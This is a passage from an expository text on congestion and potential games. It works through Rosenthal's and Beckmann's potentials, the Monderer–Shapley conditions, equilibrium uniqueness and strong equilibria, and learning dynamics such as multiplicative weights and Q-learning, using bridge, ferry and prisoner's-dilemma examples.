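The states with R = 2 and R = 3 are both equilibria. At R = 3, roads 1, 2 and 6 each carry one player and each contribute 1. Player 2 would like to avoid road 6, but if he moves to road 1 while player 1 is there, his cost rises from 2 to 4. Player 1's cost would also be 4 if he moved to road 2. They can reach the better state, R = 2, only if both switch at once, which lowers player 2's cost by 1 and leaves player 1's unchanged.

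None of the costs in this example fall with use, which in the continuum model would be enough to make every equilibrium a minimum of Beckmann's function. If each player were a crowd of small drivers with a total mass of 1, the drivers on roads 2 and 6 would have a cost of 2, while the alternative route would have a cost of 1. A whole player who switches doubles the load there, but a single small driver hardly changes it, so some of the small drivers would switch.

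Finding an equilibrium and finding the overall minimum of R are therefore different tasks. *Minimizing Rosenthal's Potential in Monotone Congestion Games* (2024) treats finding the minimum as a separate computational problem.

### Potential games

In 1996 Dov Monderer and Lloyd Shapley turned the property behind Rosenthal's proof into a definition that applies to any game. Let P be a function that gives one number for each state. They distinguished several ways in which P can follow the players' costs when one player switches and the others stay put:

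- P is an exact potential if it changes by exactly as much as the switching player's cost.
- P is a weighted potential if each player i has a fixed positive weight wᵢ, and the change in his cost is always wᵢ times the change in P.
- P is an ordinal potential if it falls whenever the switching player's cost falls, rises when it rises and stays the same when it stays the same.

Every exact potential is a weighted potential with all weights equal to 1, and every weighted potential is also an ordinal potential. A finite game with any of the three has a pure equilibrium, because no player can lower his cost in a state where P is smallest.

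R is an exact potential for the bridge example if drivers measure their costs in minutes. If they measure them in money, and a minute is worth 20 pence to some and 50 pence to others, R is a weighted potential with weights of 20 and 50. No fixed weight works for a driver whose cost is the square of his travel time, because each further minute adds more to his cost than the last. Moving from the long road to a bridge that then takes 35.5 minutes lowers his cost by 75.5 for each minute he saves, compared with 79.5 if the bridge then takes 39.5 minutes. He still gains by switching exactly when his trip gets shorter, so R remains an ordinal potential.

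Ordinal potentials also appear in economics, for example in Cournot competition, where firms choose how much to produce. *Potential Games* (Yildiz, 2024) gives an ordinal potential for firms with the same unit cost.

### Why every improvement path ends

An improvement path is a sequence of switches by one player at a time, each of which lowers the cost of the player who switches. If the game has an ordinal potential, the potential falls at every step, so the path never revisits a state. Because a finite game has finitely many states, the path must stop. It can stop only where no player can lower his cost by switching, which is a pure equilibrium. Monderer and Shapley said that a game has the finite improvement property if all its improvement paths are finite.

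In the bridge example, an improvement path that starts with everyone on the long road ends after 59 switches, when R has fallen from 4,000 to 3,115. The general argument guarantees only that a path visits no more states than the game has. With 100 drivers and two routes there are 2¹⁰⁰ states, so how long paths can get in practice needs separate study.

A game can have a pure equilibrium without this property. Apt adds a third option to matching pennies and makes both players lose a coin whenever at least one of them chooses that option. If both choose it, neither gains by switching, so the game has a pure equilibrium. But two players who start with heads and tails can repeat the matching pennies cycle forever, always choosing a best response, and never reach that equilibrium.

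A game can also have the finite improvement property without having an ordinal potential. Apt gives an example with two players and four states. Three improving switches in a row lead from one state to another, and a fourth switch would lead back to the start without changing the cost of the player who makes it. Every improvement path ends because the fourth switch is not an improvement. An ordinal potential would have to fall with each of the first three switches and stay the same on the fourth, so the starting state would need two different values, which is impossible.

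Monderer and Shapley therefore defined a weaker kind, the generalised ordinal potential, which must fall when the switching player's cost falls but may rise, fall or stay the same when that cost doesn't change. They proved that a finite game has such a potential if and only if all its improvement paths end. If they all end, the number of switches in the longest improvement path from each state is a potential of this kind, because every improving switch leads to a state with a smaller number.

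### A test with four switches

R was easy to write down because the costs came from resources. Monderer and Shapley found a test for whether a game given only as a table of costs has an exact potential. If a series of switches brings the players back to where they began, the potential must return to its original value, so the changes in the switching players' own costs must add up to zero. Checking loops of four switches is enough, where one player switches, a second player switches, the first switches back, and then the second switches back.

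Apt illustrates potentials with the prisoner's dilemma, in which two prisoners each stay silent or confess. The table below shows their costs, here in years in prison, with the first prisoner's sentence first in each cell.

| | Second stays silent | Second confesses |
|---|---|---|
| First stays silent | 1, 1 | 3, 0 |
| First confesses | 0, 3 | 2, 2 |

Both prisoners start out silent. The first confesses, and his sentence drops from one year to none. The second confesses, and his drops from three years to two. The first then returns to silence, which adds a year to his sentence, and the second does the same, which adds a year to his. The changes, −1, −1, +1 and +1, add up to zero. This is the only loop to check, because running it backwards or starting from another state gives the same condition. The game therefore has an exact potential.

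We can build the potential by giving one state any value and following the switches from there, adding each change in the switching player's cost. If the state with two silent prisoners gets the value 2, the states with one silent prisoner get 1 and the state with none gets 0, so the potential is the number of prisoners who stay silent.

Apt then changes one number, which here means that the second prisoner serves only one year if both confess. If the first prisoner has confessed, confessing now saves the second prisoner two years instead of one. The changes around the loop are −1, −2, +1 and +1, which add up to −1, so the game has no exact potential. Confessing still lowers each prisoner's sentence whatever the other does, so the number of silent prisoners is still an ordinal potential. In matching pennies, the player who switches gains two coins at each of the four steps in the loop, so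 the changes in cost add up to −8 and the game has no exact potential. It has no ordinal potential either, because the potential would have to fall four times and end where it started.

Loops of four are enough because any path between two states can be turned into any other by swapping consecutive switches by different players and by merging or splitting switches by the same player. Swapping two switches leaves the sum unchanged if their four-switch loop adds up to zero, and merging or splitting never changes it. Every path to a state therefore gives the same value for the potential there.

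Few games have an exact potential. Sandholm (2009), in *Decompositions and Potentials for Normal Form Games*, counts the independent equations a game must satisfy to have one. A game with three players and ten strategies each has 3,000 payoffs, which must satisfy 1,701 such equations. A game with costs drawn at random from a continuous range will almost certainly have no exact potential.

### Rewriting a potential game as a congestion game

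Rosenthal's proof shows that every finite congestion game has an exact potential. Monderer and Shapley proved the converse, that every finite game with an exact potential can be rewritten as a congestion game with the same players, the same number of strategies and the same costs in every state. Voorneveld, Borm and colleagues gave an easier proof of the converse in *Congestion Games and Potentials Reconsidered* (1999). Kukushkin calls their proof more transparent in *A universal construction generating potential games* (2016).

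The construction starts by splitting each player's cost into two parts:

cost to player i = P + Wᵢ,

where P is the potential and Wᵢ depends only on what the other players do. This is possible because a switch by player i changes his cost and P by the same amount, so the difference between them stays the same. *Congestion models and weighted Bayesian potential games* describes the two parts as a coordination game, in which everyone has the same interest, and a dummy game, in which a player's own choice makes no difference to him. In the prisoner's dilemma they are:

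| State | Sentences | P | W₁ | W₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both silent | 1, 1 | 2 | −1 | −1 |
| Only the first confesses | 0, 3 | 1 | −1 | 2 |
| Only the second confesses | 3, 0 | 1 | 2 | −1 |
| Both confess | 2, 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 |

The next step is to construct resources with these costs. For P, we create one resource for each state of the game. A player who picks a strategy uses the resources of all the states in which he plays that strategy. The only resource that all the players use is then the one for the actual state. A resource costs each player the value of P at its state when everybody uses it, and nothing at any lower load. If both prisoners stay silent, for example, the only resource they share is the one for "both silent", which costs each of them 2.

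For Wᵢ, there is one resource for each combination of choices the other players could make. Player i uses all of them whatever he does. Another player stays off a resource if his actual choice agrees with its combination, and uses it otherwise. Player i is therefore alone on exactly one resource, the one whose combination the others have chosen. Each resource costs the value of Wᵢ for its combination at a load of 1, and nothing at higher loads. It adds nothing to the other players' costs, because player i is always on it too. With both prisoners silent, each is alone on a resource that costs −1, which brings his total to the correct sentence of one year.

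### What the equivalence does and does not establish

Because of this equivalence, any theorem that holds for all finite congestion games, whatever their cost functions, also holds for all finite games with an exact potential. Theorems that assume rising costs do not carry over so easily, because some resources in the construction have costs that fall as more players use them. Resources can also have negative costs. Players in a potential game need not compete for anything scarce. The prisoners, for example, share no road or machine, and the eight resources were constructed only to reproduce their sentences.

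Games with an exact potential can also be represented in other ways. Kukushkin describes games in which each player has a fixed list of resources and chooses only how to use them, and proved in earlier work that a game has an exact potential if and only if it can be written in this form. *Representation of Finite Games as Network Congestion Games* shows that if players may have different weights, or different cost functions for the same road, every finite game can be written as a congestion game on a network, including matching pennies. Without these differences, only games with an exact potential can be written this way.

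The construction also needs about 6 × 10³¹ resources for 100 drivers with two routes each, to reproduce a game that needs only the bridge and the long road. Sandholm points out, in the paper on continuous player sets, that the number of resources grows exponentially with the number of players, so the method cannot be used for a continuum. The converse is also false for a continuum.

For example, suppose a continuum of players with total mass 1 choose among three strategies with loads a, b and c, and the strategies cost 2ab, a² and 0. This game has the potential a²b, whose partial derivatives with respect to a, b and c are these costs. Now suppose a mass of 0.1 moves from the third strategy to the second. In a congestion game, this move can change the difference in cost between the first and third strategies only through resources that the third strategy alone uses, whose load is c, and resources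 that the first and second share but the third does not use, whose load is 1 − c. Every other resource keeps its load, affects both costs equally, or affects neither. The change must therefore be the same whenever c falls from 0.4 to 0.3. But in this game the difference is 2ab, which rises by 0.04 if a is 0.2 and by 0.08 if a is 0.4, so no set of resources can produce these costs, whatever their cost functions.

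## How many equilibria are there, and how do they differ?

With a continuum of players and costs that never fall as use rises, a congestion game can have many equilibria, but each resource has the same cost in every one. With a finite number of players, or with costs that fall as use rises, players may face higher costs in one equilibrium than in another.

### Different routes, same road loads

Suppose that the bridge and the long road both lead to a square, where drivers continue along East Street or West Street. Each street takes 5 + m/10 minutes when m cars use it. In equilibrium, 60 drivers cross the bridge, 40 take the long road and 50 use each street, so every trip takes 50 minutes. The convexity of Beckmann's function fixes these loads, but it does not fix how drivers combine the roads. Each column of the table is an equilibrium:

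| Route | Drivers | Drivers | Drivers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bridge, East Street | 10 | 30 | 50 |
| Bridge, West Street | 50 | 30 | 10 |
| Long road, East Street | 40 | 20 | 0 |
| Long road, West Street | 0 | 20 | 40 |

A planner who asks how many bridge users would suffer from roadworks on East Street could get any answer from 10 to 50. Changing the cost functions slightly would shift this range only a little.

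### Why differences between people usually leave one equilibrium

*Generic Uniqueness of Equilibrium in Large Crowding Games* (Milchtaich, 2000) studies a continuum of players who each choose a single resource. Congestion may affect some players more than others, but a higher load makes any resource strictly worse for everyone. Milchtaich proves, without using a potential function, that the loads and each player's cost are the same in every equilibrium.

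If two equilibria, E and F, had different loads, some roads would be busier in E than in F. Anyone who uses one of these roads in E is worse off than in F, because in F he could have used the same road at a lower cost. Anyone who is worse off in E must also use one of these roads in F, because he could have used any other road in E at no higher cost than in F. So everyone who is on these roads in E is also on them in F. The roads therefore cannot all be busier in E, and the two equilibria must have the same loads.

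The equilibrium is also unique in almost all of these games. The earlier example, with 50 drivers from the north of the suburb and 50 from the south, is an exception, because the 60 bridge users could be any mixture of the two groups. A northerner on the bridge and a southerner on the long road can trade places without changing any load or anyone's travel time. But if southerners need one extra minute to reach the bridge, only one division is an equilibrium. All 50 northerners and 8 of the southerners cross the bridge, which takes 39 minutes. Southerners then need 40 minutes by either route, while northerners strictly prefer the bridge.

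Milchtaich describes the general pattern with a diagram that draws a line from each group to every resource that has the lowest cost for it in equilibrium. If the lines form a closed loop, players can trade places around it. He shows that games with no such loops and a unique equilibrium are generic, meaning that an arbitrarily small change in the costs can turn any game into one of them. If the number of groups is finite, the game keeps both properties after any further change that is small enough.

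A diagram without loops has few lines, so the number of groups that are indifferent between several resources must be smaller than the number of resources. Milchtaich applies this to animal species that compete for food in several habitats. Generically, the number of species that feed in more than one habitat should be smaller than the number of habitats. His theorem doesn't cover drivers who combine several roads, so it doesn't rule out the range of route choices through the square.

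### Externality symmetry

Beckmann's function exists because strategies affect each other symmetrically. Let Cᵢ be the cost of strategy i and xᵢ the number of people who use it. Sandholm calls the following condition externality symmetry:

∂Cᵢ/∂xⱼ = ∂Cⱼ/∂xᵢ for every pair of strategies i and j.

One more user of strategy j must raise the cost of strategy i by as much as one more user of i raises the cost of j. If the costs are smooth, this condition holds exactly when there is a function whose partial derivatives are the costs of the strategies, because the order of taking two derivatives does not matter.

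Shared resources guarantee the symmetry. One more user of j adds to the load on every resource in j, but this affects users of i only on the resources that the two strategies share. The cost of i therefore rises at the rate

the sum of cₑ′(xₑ) over all resources e in both i and j,

where cₑ′ is the slope of the cost function. Exchanging i and j leaves this sum unchanged, which is why commuters and townspeople on the same street delay each other equally. The cost functions can have any slopes, so the symmetry also holds for resources that improve with use.

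But the condition is stronger than equilibrium requires. Suppose that bridge traffic blocks the entrance to a car park that all 100 drivers use, adding n/10 minutes to everyone's trip when n drivers cross the bridge. The effects are no longer symmetric, because an extra driver on the bridge now delays those on the long road, but not vice versa. Yet nobody has a new reason to switch, since both routes are slower by the same amount. Sixty drivers still cross the bridge, and every trip takes 46 minutes.

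*Potential in Population Games* (Milchtaich 2024, published in *Economic Theory* in 2026) gives a more general definition that covers such cases directly. As the population moves in a straight line from any state y to any other state x, the slope of the potential at each point must equal an individual's average cost of choosing as in x minus the average cost of choosing as in y, both at the current loads. Any cost that everyone bears regardless of their choice cancels out. Sandholm can also find a potential whenever a single population has only two strategies, but he has to define costs for numbers of players that never occur.

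Milchtaich shows that, as with Beckmann's function, every local minimum of such a potential is an equilibrium, and every equilibrium is a global minimum if the potential is convex. He also shows that if people switch gradually, the savings from their own switches add up to the fall in the potential. If all 100 drivers start on the bridge and 40 gradually leave, those 40 save 400 minutes in total by switching, and Beckmann's function falls by the same amount. Total travel time falls by 2,000 minutes because each switch also saves time for the drivers still on the bridge.

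### Three equilibria when a cost falls with use

If a cost falls with use, the potential still exists but may no longer be convex. For example, suppose a ferry replaces the bridge. Its operator adds sailings as passenger numbers grow, which shortens the journey until queues at the pier outweigh the benefit. With n passengers, the ferry takes 80 − 1.7n + n²/80 minutes. The long road now slows with traffic too, taking 20 + m/5 minutes with m cars. There are still 100 travellers.

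| Ferry passengers | Minutes by ferry | Minutes by road | Beckmann's function |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80 | 40 | 3,000 |
| 20 | 51 | 36 | 3,533 |
| 40 | 32 | 32 | 3,667 |
| 60 | 23 | 28 | 3,600 |
| 80 | 24 | 24 | 3,533 |
| 100 | 35 | 20 | 3,667 |

The equilibria are at 0, 40 and 80 passengers, with trips of 40, 32 and 24 minutes. Costs are therefore no longer unique, even with a continuum of players. Beckmann's function is lowest when the ferry is empty, which is the worst of the three equilibria for everyone.

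The function has a local maximum at 40 passengers, which is possible because it curves downward below 60. Its slope is zero at the maximum, so the Kuhn–Tucker conditions still hold. Sandholm gives a similar example in which people choose one of two strategies, meet at random, and benefit only if their choices match. An even split is an equilibrium, but if slightly more than half of the people choose one strategy, that strategy becomes the better choice.

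As with the earlier ferry, the middle equilibrium disappears if there are 100 separate travellers, leaving only 0 and 80 as pure equilibria. Dividing the same traffic among more travellers does not create a pure equilibrium near 40, because a traveller who joins the ferry always speeds it up slightly.

### Two drivers and two bridges

In Rosenthal's example with six roads, one of the two players has a higher cost in one equilibrium than in the other. Both players can also have higher costs in one equilibrium than in another, again without any cost that falls with use. Suppose one driver lives next to a north bridge and another next to a south bridge. Crossing either bridge takes 10 minutes if one driver uses it and 20 minutes if both do. Driving to the more distant bridge adds 5 minutes. The table gives the northern driver's time first.

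| | Southerner uses south bridge | Southerner uses north bridge |
|---|---|---|
| Northerner uses north bridge | 10, 10 | 20, 25 |
| Northerner uses south bridge | 25, 20 | 15, 15 |

If each of the two drivers uses the bridge nearer to him, their total travel time is 20 minutes. If each uses the more distant bridge, the total is 30 minutes, but this is also an equilibrium. A driver who switched alone to his nearer bridge would take 20 minutes instead of 15, because he would share it with the other driver.

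Milchtaich points out that if there are as many players as resources and sharing is costly enough, every way of giving each player a different resource is an equilibrium. With ten players and ten resources, there are 3,628,800 equilibria.

### What happens as players become smaller

The bad equilibrium depends on the delay that a single driver causes. Suppose each driver is replaced by three from the same place, each a third of the original size, and all six use the more distant bridge. A driver who switches to his nearer bridge raises its load only from 1 to 4/3, so his trip takes 13.3 minutes instead of 15. If each driver is replaced by three or more equal smaller ones, the only pure equilibrium is for everyone to use their nearer bridge.

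Milchtaich proves a general version of this for games in which each player chooses one resource. As the copies become more numerous and proportionally smaller, all pure equilibria approach the continuum equilibrium if that equilibrium is unique, which it generically is.

Sandholm instead compares the potential functions for games with identical players. If a sequence of finite games converges as the number of players grows, their potentials, suitably scaled, approach the potential of a game with a continuum of players. In the original bridge example, Rosenthal's function R and Beckmann's function differ by n/4. Replacing each car with ten smaller drivers, and weighting each driver by size in R, reduces the gap to n/40.

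The convergence theorem by Cominetti and colleagues, described earlier, applies to the equilibria themselves and allows strategies with several resources and players of different sizes. If every cost strictly rises with use, the loads converge to the unique equilibrium loads of the continuum game, whichever equilibrium the players choose in each finite game. If some costs are constant, the continuum game may have several equilibrium loads, and the finite equilibria need not converge to one of them. But if a sequence of finite equilibria converges, its limit is an equilibrium of the continuum game.

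The proof also shows why randomised choices matter less as the players get smaller. The players randomise independently, so the variance of a road's load is at most a quarter of the total traffic multiplied by the size of the largest player. This is why the typical deviation in the bridge example dropped from about five cars to half a car when the players became a hundred times smaller.

The equilibrium that remains in the limit is not always the better one. Cominetti and colleagues give an example, restated here in minutes. Two drivers travel from A to D. The narrow roads A–B and C–D take 10 minutes with one driver and 20 with two. The wide roads B–D and A–C always take 20 minutes, and a link from B to C takes no time. If one driver takes A–B–D and the other takes A–C–D, each needs 30 minutes. If both take A–B–C–D, each needs 40 minutes. Both states are equilibria because neither driver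 can save time by switching alone, although each has another route that would take exactly as long.

If a continuum of small drivers replaces the two, the only equilibrium is for everyone to use the link, and each trip takes 40 minutes. With 100 drivers, each a fiftieth of the original size, a pure equilibrium can have at most one driver on each route that avoids the link, and every trip takes at least 39.6 minutes. The good equilibrium existed with two drivers because a driver who switched to the link would slow the second narrow road enough to cancel his gain.

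### Can a group do better by switching together?

In an equilibrium, no player can gain by switching alone, but several players might gain by switching together. An equilibrium is strong if no group can change its strategies so that every member gains. Ron Holzman and Nissan Law-Yone showed in 1997 that if costs never fall with use and each player chooses a single resource, every pure equilibrium is strong. In *Strong and Correlated Strong Equilibria in Monotone Congestion Games* (2006), Rozenfeld and Tennenholtz discuss this result alongside their own for falling costs.

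To see why it holds, suppose that a group leaves an equilibrium and every member gains. If the load on some resource rises, at least one member has joined it. That member's cost is now at least what it would have been had he switched there alone, and switching alone would not have helped him, so he has not gained. If no load rises, then no load changes, because the number of players is the same. Every member must then have moved to a resource that already had a lower cost than his own. For the load there to stay the same, another member must have left it for a resource with a still lower cost, and so on. This cannot continue forever because the number of resources is finite.

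In the bridge example, total travel time would be lowest if 30 of the 60 bridge users left the bridge. Those who stayed would cross in 25 minutes, but those who left would still need 40. An agreement to reach the lowest total would therefore benefit everyone taking part only if those who stayed compensated those who left.

The result can fail when players use several resources. The two drivers on the wrong bridges would both save 5 minutes by trading places. Both can gain because each also uses an access road that the other does not need. Holzman and Law-Yone showed that rising costs can leave a game without any strong equilibrium exactly when there are two resources such that one strategy uses both, and each also appears in a strategy without the other. The narrow roads A–B and C–D are such a pair.

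Holzman and Monderer (2014), in *Strong equilibrium in network congestion games*, extend this to networks where players may have different origins and destinations. With rising costs, every pure equilibrium is strong if the network is extension-parallel, meaning that it can be built from single roads by joining parts side by side, or end to end if at least one of the two parts is a single road. The bridge and the long road, side by side and followed by one city street, form such a network. If drivers can choose between East Street and West Street at the square, the network is not extension-parallel, because the two parts joined end to end each contain more than one road. For every network outside this class, there are rising costs that give a game with no strong equilibrium.

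If all costs fall with use, an equilibrium need not be strong even when each player chooses one resource. In Apt's example, two people who share the more expensive road would both save money by moving to the cheaper one together. Rozenfeld and Tennenholtz show that such games still have at least one strong equilibrium. To find one, they calculate what each resource would cost if everyone who can use it did so. They then assign everyone who can use the cheapest resource to it, and repeat the procedure with the remaining players and resources.

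When some costs rise with use and others fall, a game may have no strong equilibrium. In an example by Holzman and Monderer, two players choose between roads a and b. Road a costs 0 for one user and 2 each for two, while road b costs 3 for one user and 1 each for two. Each player has a lower cost on road a whatever the other does, so both take it at a cost of 2 each, although moving to road b together would lower that to 1.

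## Do players who adjust step by step reach equilibrium, and how fast?

Players who adjust gradually, or one at a time, approach an equilibrium in any congestion game. Players who all react at once may overshoot it repeatedly. Even when adjustment converges, it can take more steps than any real group of players could make. In some games, a computer can find an equilibrium quickly even though the players cannot. Whether adjustment converges, how long it takes and how hard an equilibrium is to compute are therefore separate questions.

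### Gradual adjustment

Sandholm proved convergence for a continuum of players who adjust continuously, without choosing a particular rule for switching. Let Cᵢ be the cost of strategy i and vᵢ the rate at which its traffic grows, which is negative if players are leaving it. Besides requiring that these rates vary smoothly with the loads, he imposed two conditions:

- Positive correlation: whenever traffic is shifting, the sum of vᵢ × Cᵢ over all strategies is negative. On balance, players move from more expensive strategies to cheaper ones.
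- Noncomplacency: traffic stops shifting only at an equilibrium.

The slope of Beckmann's function B with respect to the traffic on strategy i is Cᵢ, so the sum in the first condition is also the rate at which B changes. For example, if r drivers a day switch from a full bridge to the long road, B changes at a rate of 60 × (−r) + 40 × r = −20r.

B therefore falls as long as traffic is shifting. The loads cannot cycle or wander chaotically, because B would then have to return to an earlier value. They can only approach states where traffic no longer shifts, and by the second condition these are equilibria.

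The second condition excludes some well-known rules. If drivers only copy each other's routes and all 100 are on the bridge, nobody discovers the long road, and their trips continue to take 60 minutes. The replicator dynamics, a standard rule in evolutionary game theory, has this defect. A rule satisfies both conditions if players reconsider at random and those who switch choose among the better-than-average strategies, each with probability proportional to its advantage over the average.

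Players who reach an equilibrium may not reach a good one. The ferry with equilibria at 0, 40 and 80 passengers loses all its passengers if it starts with fewer than 40, and ends with 80 if it starts with more. The equilibrium at 40 is unstable because it is a local maximum of B. Sandholm shows that small disturbances cannot move the population far from a local minimum.

In the finite model, players who switch one at a time always reach a pure equilibrium, because congestion games have the finite improvement property.

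### When everyone reacts to yesterday's traffic

An adjustment toward equilibrium can be so large that it overshoots. Suppose 68 drivers cross the bridge on Monday and take 44 minutes, four more than on the long road. Overnight, a number of drivers proportional to the difference in time leave the slower route. The table shows the load on the bridge for several strengths of reaction, treating drivers as divisible.

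| Day | 1 driver switches per minute of difference | 3 drivers | 4 drivers | 5 drivers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | 68 | 68 | 68 | 68 |
| Tuesday | 64 | 56 | 52 | 48 |
| Wednesday | 62 | 62 | 68 | 78 |
| Thursday | 61 | 59 | 52 | 33 |
| Friday | 60.5 | 60.5 | 68 | 100 |

If k drivers switch per minute of difference, the distance from 60 is multiplied by 1 − k/2 each night. The distance halves when k is 1 or 3, but when k is 3 the load also jumps to the other side of 60. When k is 4, the distance stays the same, so a load of 68 is followed by one of 52, and B is 3,116 at both. When k is 5, the swings grow until all 100 drivers are on the bridge, and from then on everyone switches every night. In each case drivers leave the slower route for the faster one, as positive correlation requires. They overshoot 60 when each reacts to yesterday's times without allowing for the others who are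 doing the same.

These swings waste time even when they average out. If the rule with four drivers per minute starts from a full bridge, the load alternates between 100 and 20 drivers. The average load is 60, the same as in equilibrium, and the bridge takes 40 minutes on average, the same as the long road. But the average trip takes 48 minutes, because far more drivers use the bridge on its slow days than on its fast ones. A driver who always took the same route, whichever it was, would average 40 minutes.

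### Cycles and chaos under a standard learning rule

Computer scientists have studied the same problem with a rule called multiplicative weights. Each player picks a strategy at random, according to a probability he assigns to each. After every round he multiplies each probability by a factor that is smaller the more the strategy cost, then rescales the probabilities to sum to one. The factor for a strategy of cost C is 1 − εC in the linear version and (1 − ε)^C in the exponential version, where ε is the step size. Researchers often treat the two versions as interchangeable.

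*Multiplicative Weights Update with Constant Step-Size in Congestion Games* (Palaiopanos, Panageas and Piliouras, 2017) shows that the linear and exponential versions of multiplicative weights can behave very differently. In the linear version, the expected value of Rosenthal's function R falls in every round until the probabilities stop changing. This holds in every finite congestion game, even though all players update at once and may have different step sizes. The only condition is that 1 − εC is positive in every possible outcome, where ε is a player's step size and C is the cost of a strategy. If the points where the probabilities stop changing are isolated, and every strategy starts with a positive probability, the players converge to an equilibrium, possibly a randomised one.

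The exponential version can fail with just two players and two resources. In the paper's first example, each resource costs half its load, and ε is 1 − e⁻¹⁰, so each additional unit of cost divides a strategy's weight by about 22,000. If both players start with the same probability of choosing the first resource, they almost always end up in a cycle. Each picks it with probability about 14.5% in one round and about 85.5% in the next, and they keep alternating forever around the equilibrium at 50%. With the same ε, the linear version takes them from 85.5% to almost exactly 50% in one round.

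In the second example, the resources cost 0.25 and 0.35 times their loads, and ε is 1 − e⁻⁴⁰. The exponential version then has a cycle of length three. A theorem of Li and Yorke implies that it also has cycles of every other length, and uncountably many starting points that lead to chaotic paths. Any two of these paths repeatedly come arbitrarily close together and then separate.

These step sizes are extreme, and one might expect a modest step to cure the problem. Chotibut, Falniowski and colleagues (2019), in *The route to chaos in routing games*, found that for any fixed step, enough traffic brings it back. They studied a continuum of players, with total mass N, who choose between two routes whose costs are proportional to their loads. If x is the share of players on the first route, the exponential version gives the next day's share as

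x / (x + (1 − x) × exp(a(x − b))).

Here b is the equilibrium share, and a, which measures how strongly the population reacts, equals N × ln(1/(1 − ε)) times the sum of the two routes' cost slopes. Doubling the traffic doubles every difference in cost, so players using the same learning rule react twice as strongly.

The equilibrium becomes unstable when a exceeds 2/(b(1 − b)), which is 8 if the players split evenly at equilibrium. In that case, every path that starts with some traffic on both routes converges to the even split when a is at most 8. Above 8, almost every path approaches a two-day cycle in which the busier route changes each day. If the equilibrium split is uneven, cycles of every length and chaos always appear once a is large enough.

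The bridge example fits this formula because the travel times of its two routes differ by 50(x − 0.6) minutes. With b = 0.6, the threshold is 8.33. Drivers exceed it if each additional minute of travel cuts a route's weight by more than about 15%. Near the equilibrium, a 15% cut moves about four drivers for each minute of difference between the routes, which matches the limit in the table above.

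On every such path, Chotibut and colleagues proved, the average share on each route over time is exactly the equilibrium share. A planner who looked only at average traffic counts would think that the theory worked. But the long-run average total cost, divided by the lowest possible total cost, is

1 + (variance of x)/(b(1 − b)).

This approaches 2 with an even split and heavy traffic, because each day almost everyone takes the same route. The equilibrium would have the lowest possible total cost.

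The two papers are consistent, since the linear version requires ε to be smaller than one divided by the highest possible cost, so a game with more traffic and higher costs requires a smaller step. A common remedy for the exponential version is to shrink the step over time, but Chotibut and colleagues point out that with many players the chaotic phase may still last arbitrarily long, and that it never ends if traffic keeps growing enough to offset the smaller step. Overshooting is easy in their model because, in its basic form, all players apply the same rule to the same information at the same moment. Commuters who reconsider on different days are closer to the gradual adjustment that Sandholm describes. Laboratory experiments, discussed later, give some evidence on how people actually adjust.

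### When some players learn faster than others

Michailidis, Ghebreab and Santos (2026), in *Inequality in Congestion Games with Learning Agents*, asked who gains from a new transport link if some commuters adapt to it sooner than others. They simulated 200 commuters, half from each of two origins, all travelling to the same destination. The commuters choose routes by Q-learning. Each keeps an estimate of every route's cost and, after a trip, moves the estimate for the route he took a fraction of the way towards the cost he experienced. That fraction is the learning rate. He usually takes the route with the lowest estimated cost but sometimes tries one at random, less often as time passes. The researchers repeated each 10,000-step simulation 40 times. They kept the average learning rate at 0.2 and varied the ratio of the two origins' learning rates from 5:1 to 1:5.

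One network was artificial, and adding a free link to it raises the total cost at equilibrium from 300 to 400, although 300 is still achievable. The other was a simplified map of the Amsterdam metro at three stages. The table gives the metro's equilibrium costs before any learning.

| Stage of the metro | Total cost at equilibrium | Extra average cost for passengers from the west |
|---|---|---|
| Before the North–South line opened in 2018 | 9,700 | 27.00 |
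| With the North–South line | 7,349 | 13.75 |
| With a hypothetical line from the west to Amstel station | 6,648 | 4.52 |

By this calculation, each extension makes the network both faster and fairer. All three equilibria also have the lowest possible total cost.

The learning commuters did not always reach equilibrium. In the artificial network with the new link, groups with equal learning rates ended with a total cost above the optimum but below the equilibrium level, and neither origin had a lasting advantage. With unequal rates, the total was similar, but the faster learners still had shorter trips when the simulation ended. In the metro with the North–South line, total cost eventually reached its equilibrium level at every ratio of learning rates, though at extreme ratios this took thousands of steps. When passengers from the east learned faster, those from the west ended with longer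 trips than in equilibrium. With the hypothetical line, total cost stayed permanently above the optimum at some ratios.

The study uses fast learning as a proxy for money, time and information, based on research finding that wealthier people are more willing to explore. It does not measure how fast real passengers in Amsterdam learn. It shows that unequal learning can produce lasting inequality in a network that would have little inequality at equilibrium, but not how large the effect is in any real city.

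### How many switches it takes

Players who switch one at a time reach an equilibrium quickly if each of them uses a single resource. Ackermann, Röglin and Vöcking (2006) give a short proof in *On the Impact of Combinatorial Structure on Congestion Games*, extending earlier work by Ieong and others. With n players and m resources, there are at most n × m different costs, one for each resource at each load. The proof ranks these costs from lowest to highest and replaces each cost with its rank. A player who moves to a cheaper resource also moves to a lower rank, so Rosenthal's function, calculated with ranks, falls by at least 1. The function is a sum of n ranks, none higher than n × m, so the players can make at most n² × m switches. For 100 drivers and two routes the limit is 20,000, though 59 switches are enough if everyone starts on the long road.

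The proof works for any cost functions, but it can fail if players use several resources at once. Suppose the costs are 4, 5 and 10, with ranks 1, 2 and 3. A player who switches from the resource that costs 10 to the two that cost 4 and 5 saves 1, but the sum of his ranks stays at 3.

Ackermann and colleagues found exactly which sets of strategies avoid this. All of a player's strategies must contain the same number of resources, and for any two of them, S and T, the player must be able to replace any resource that is only in S with some resource that is only in T and still have a permitted strategy. Mathematicians call this structure a matroid. For example, a firm may need any three of ten servers, or a set of cables that connects all its offices without a loop. When a player in such a game switches to his best strategy, each resource he drops can be paired with one he adds that costs no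 more, and in at least one pair the added resource costs less. The sum of ranks therefore falls again, and the players need at most n² × m × k switches, where k is the largest number of resources in a strategy.

If the players' strategies lack this structure, even after removing strategies that are never worth using, there are games in which the number of switches grows exponentially. Such games can be built from players who trade one resource for two or more, linked like the digits of a counter, where each digit changes many times before the next changes once. Routes through a road network generally lack this structure, because a driver may exchange one long road for several short ones.

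### Finding an equilibrium by computer

An equilibrium may be easy to find even when improvement paths are long, because a computer need not imitate the players. Fabrikant, Papadimitriou and Talwar (2004), in *The Complexity of Pure Nash Equilibria*, asked whether any method always finds one in polynomial time, meaning time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the game's description.

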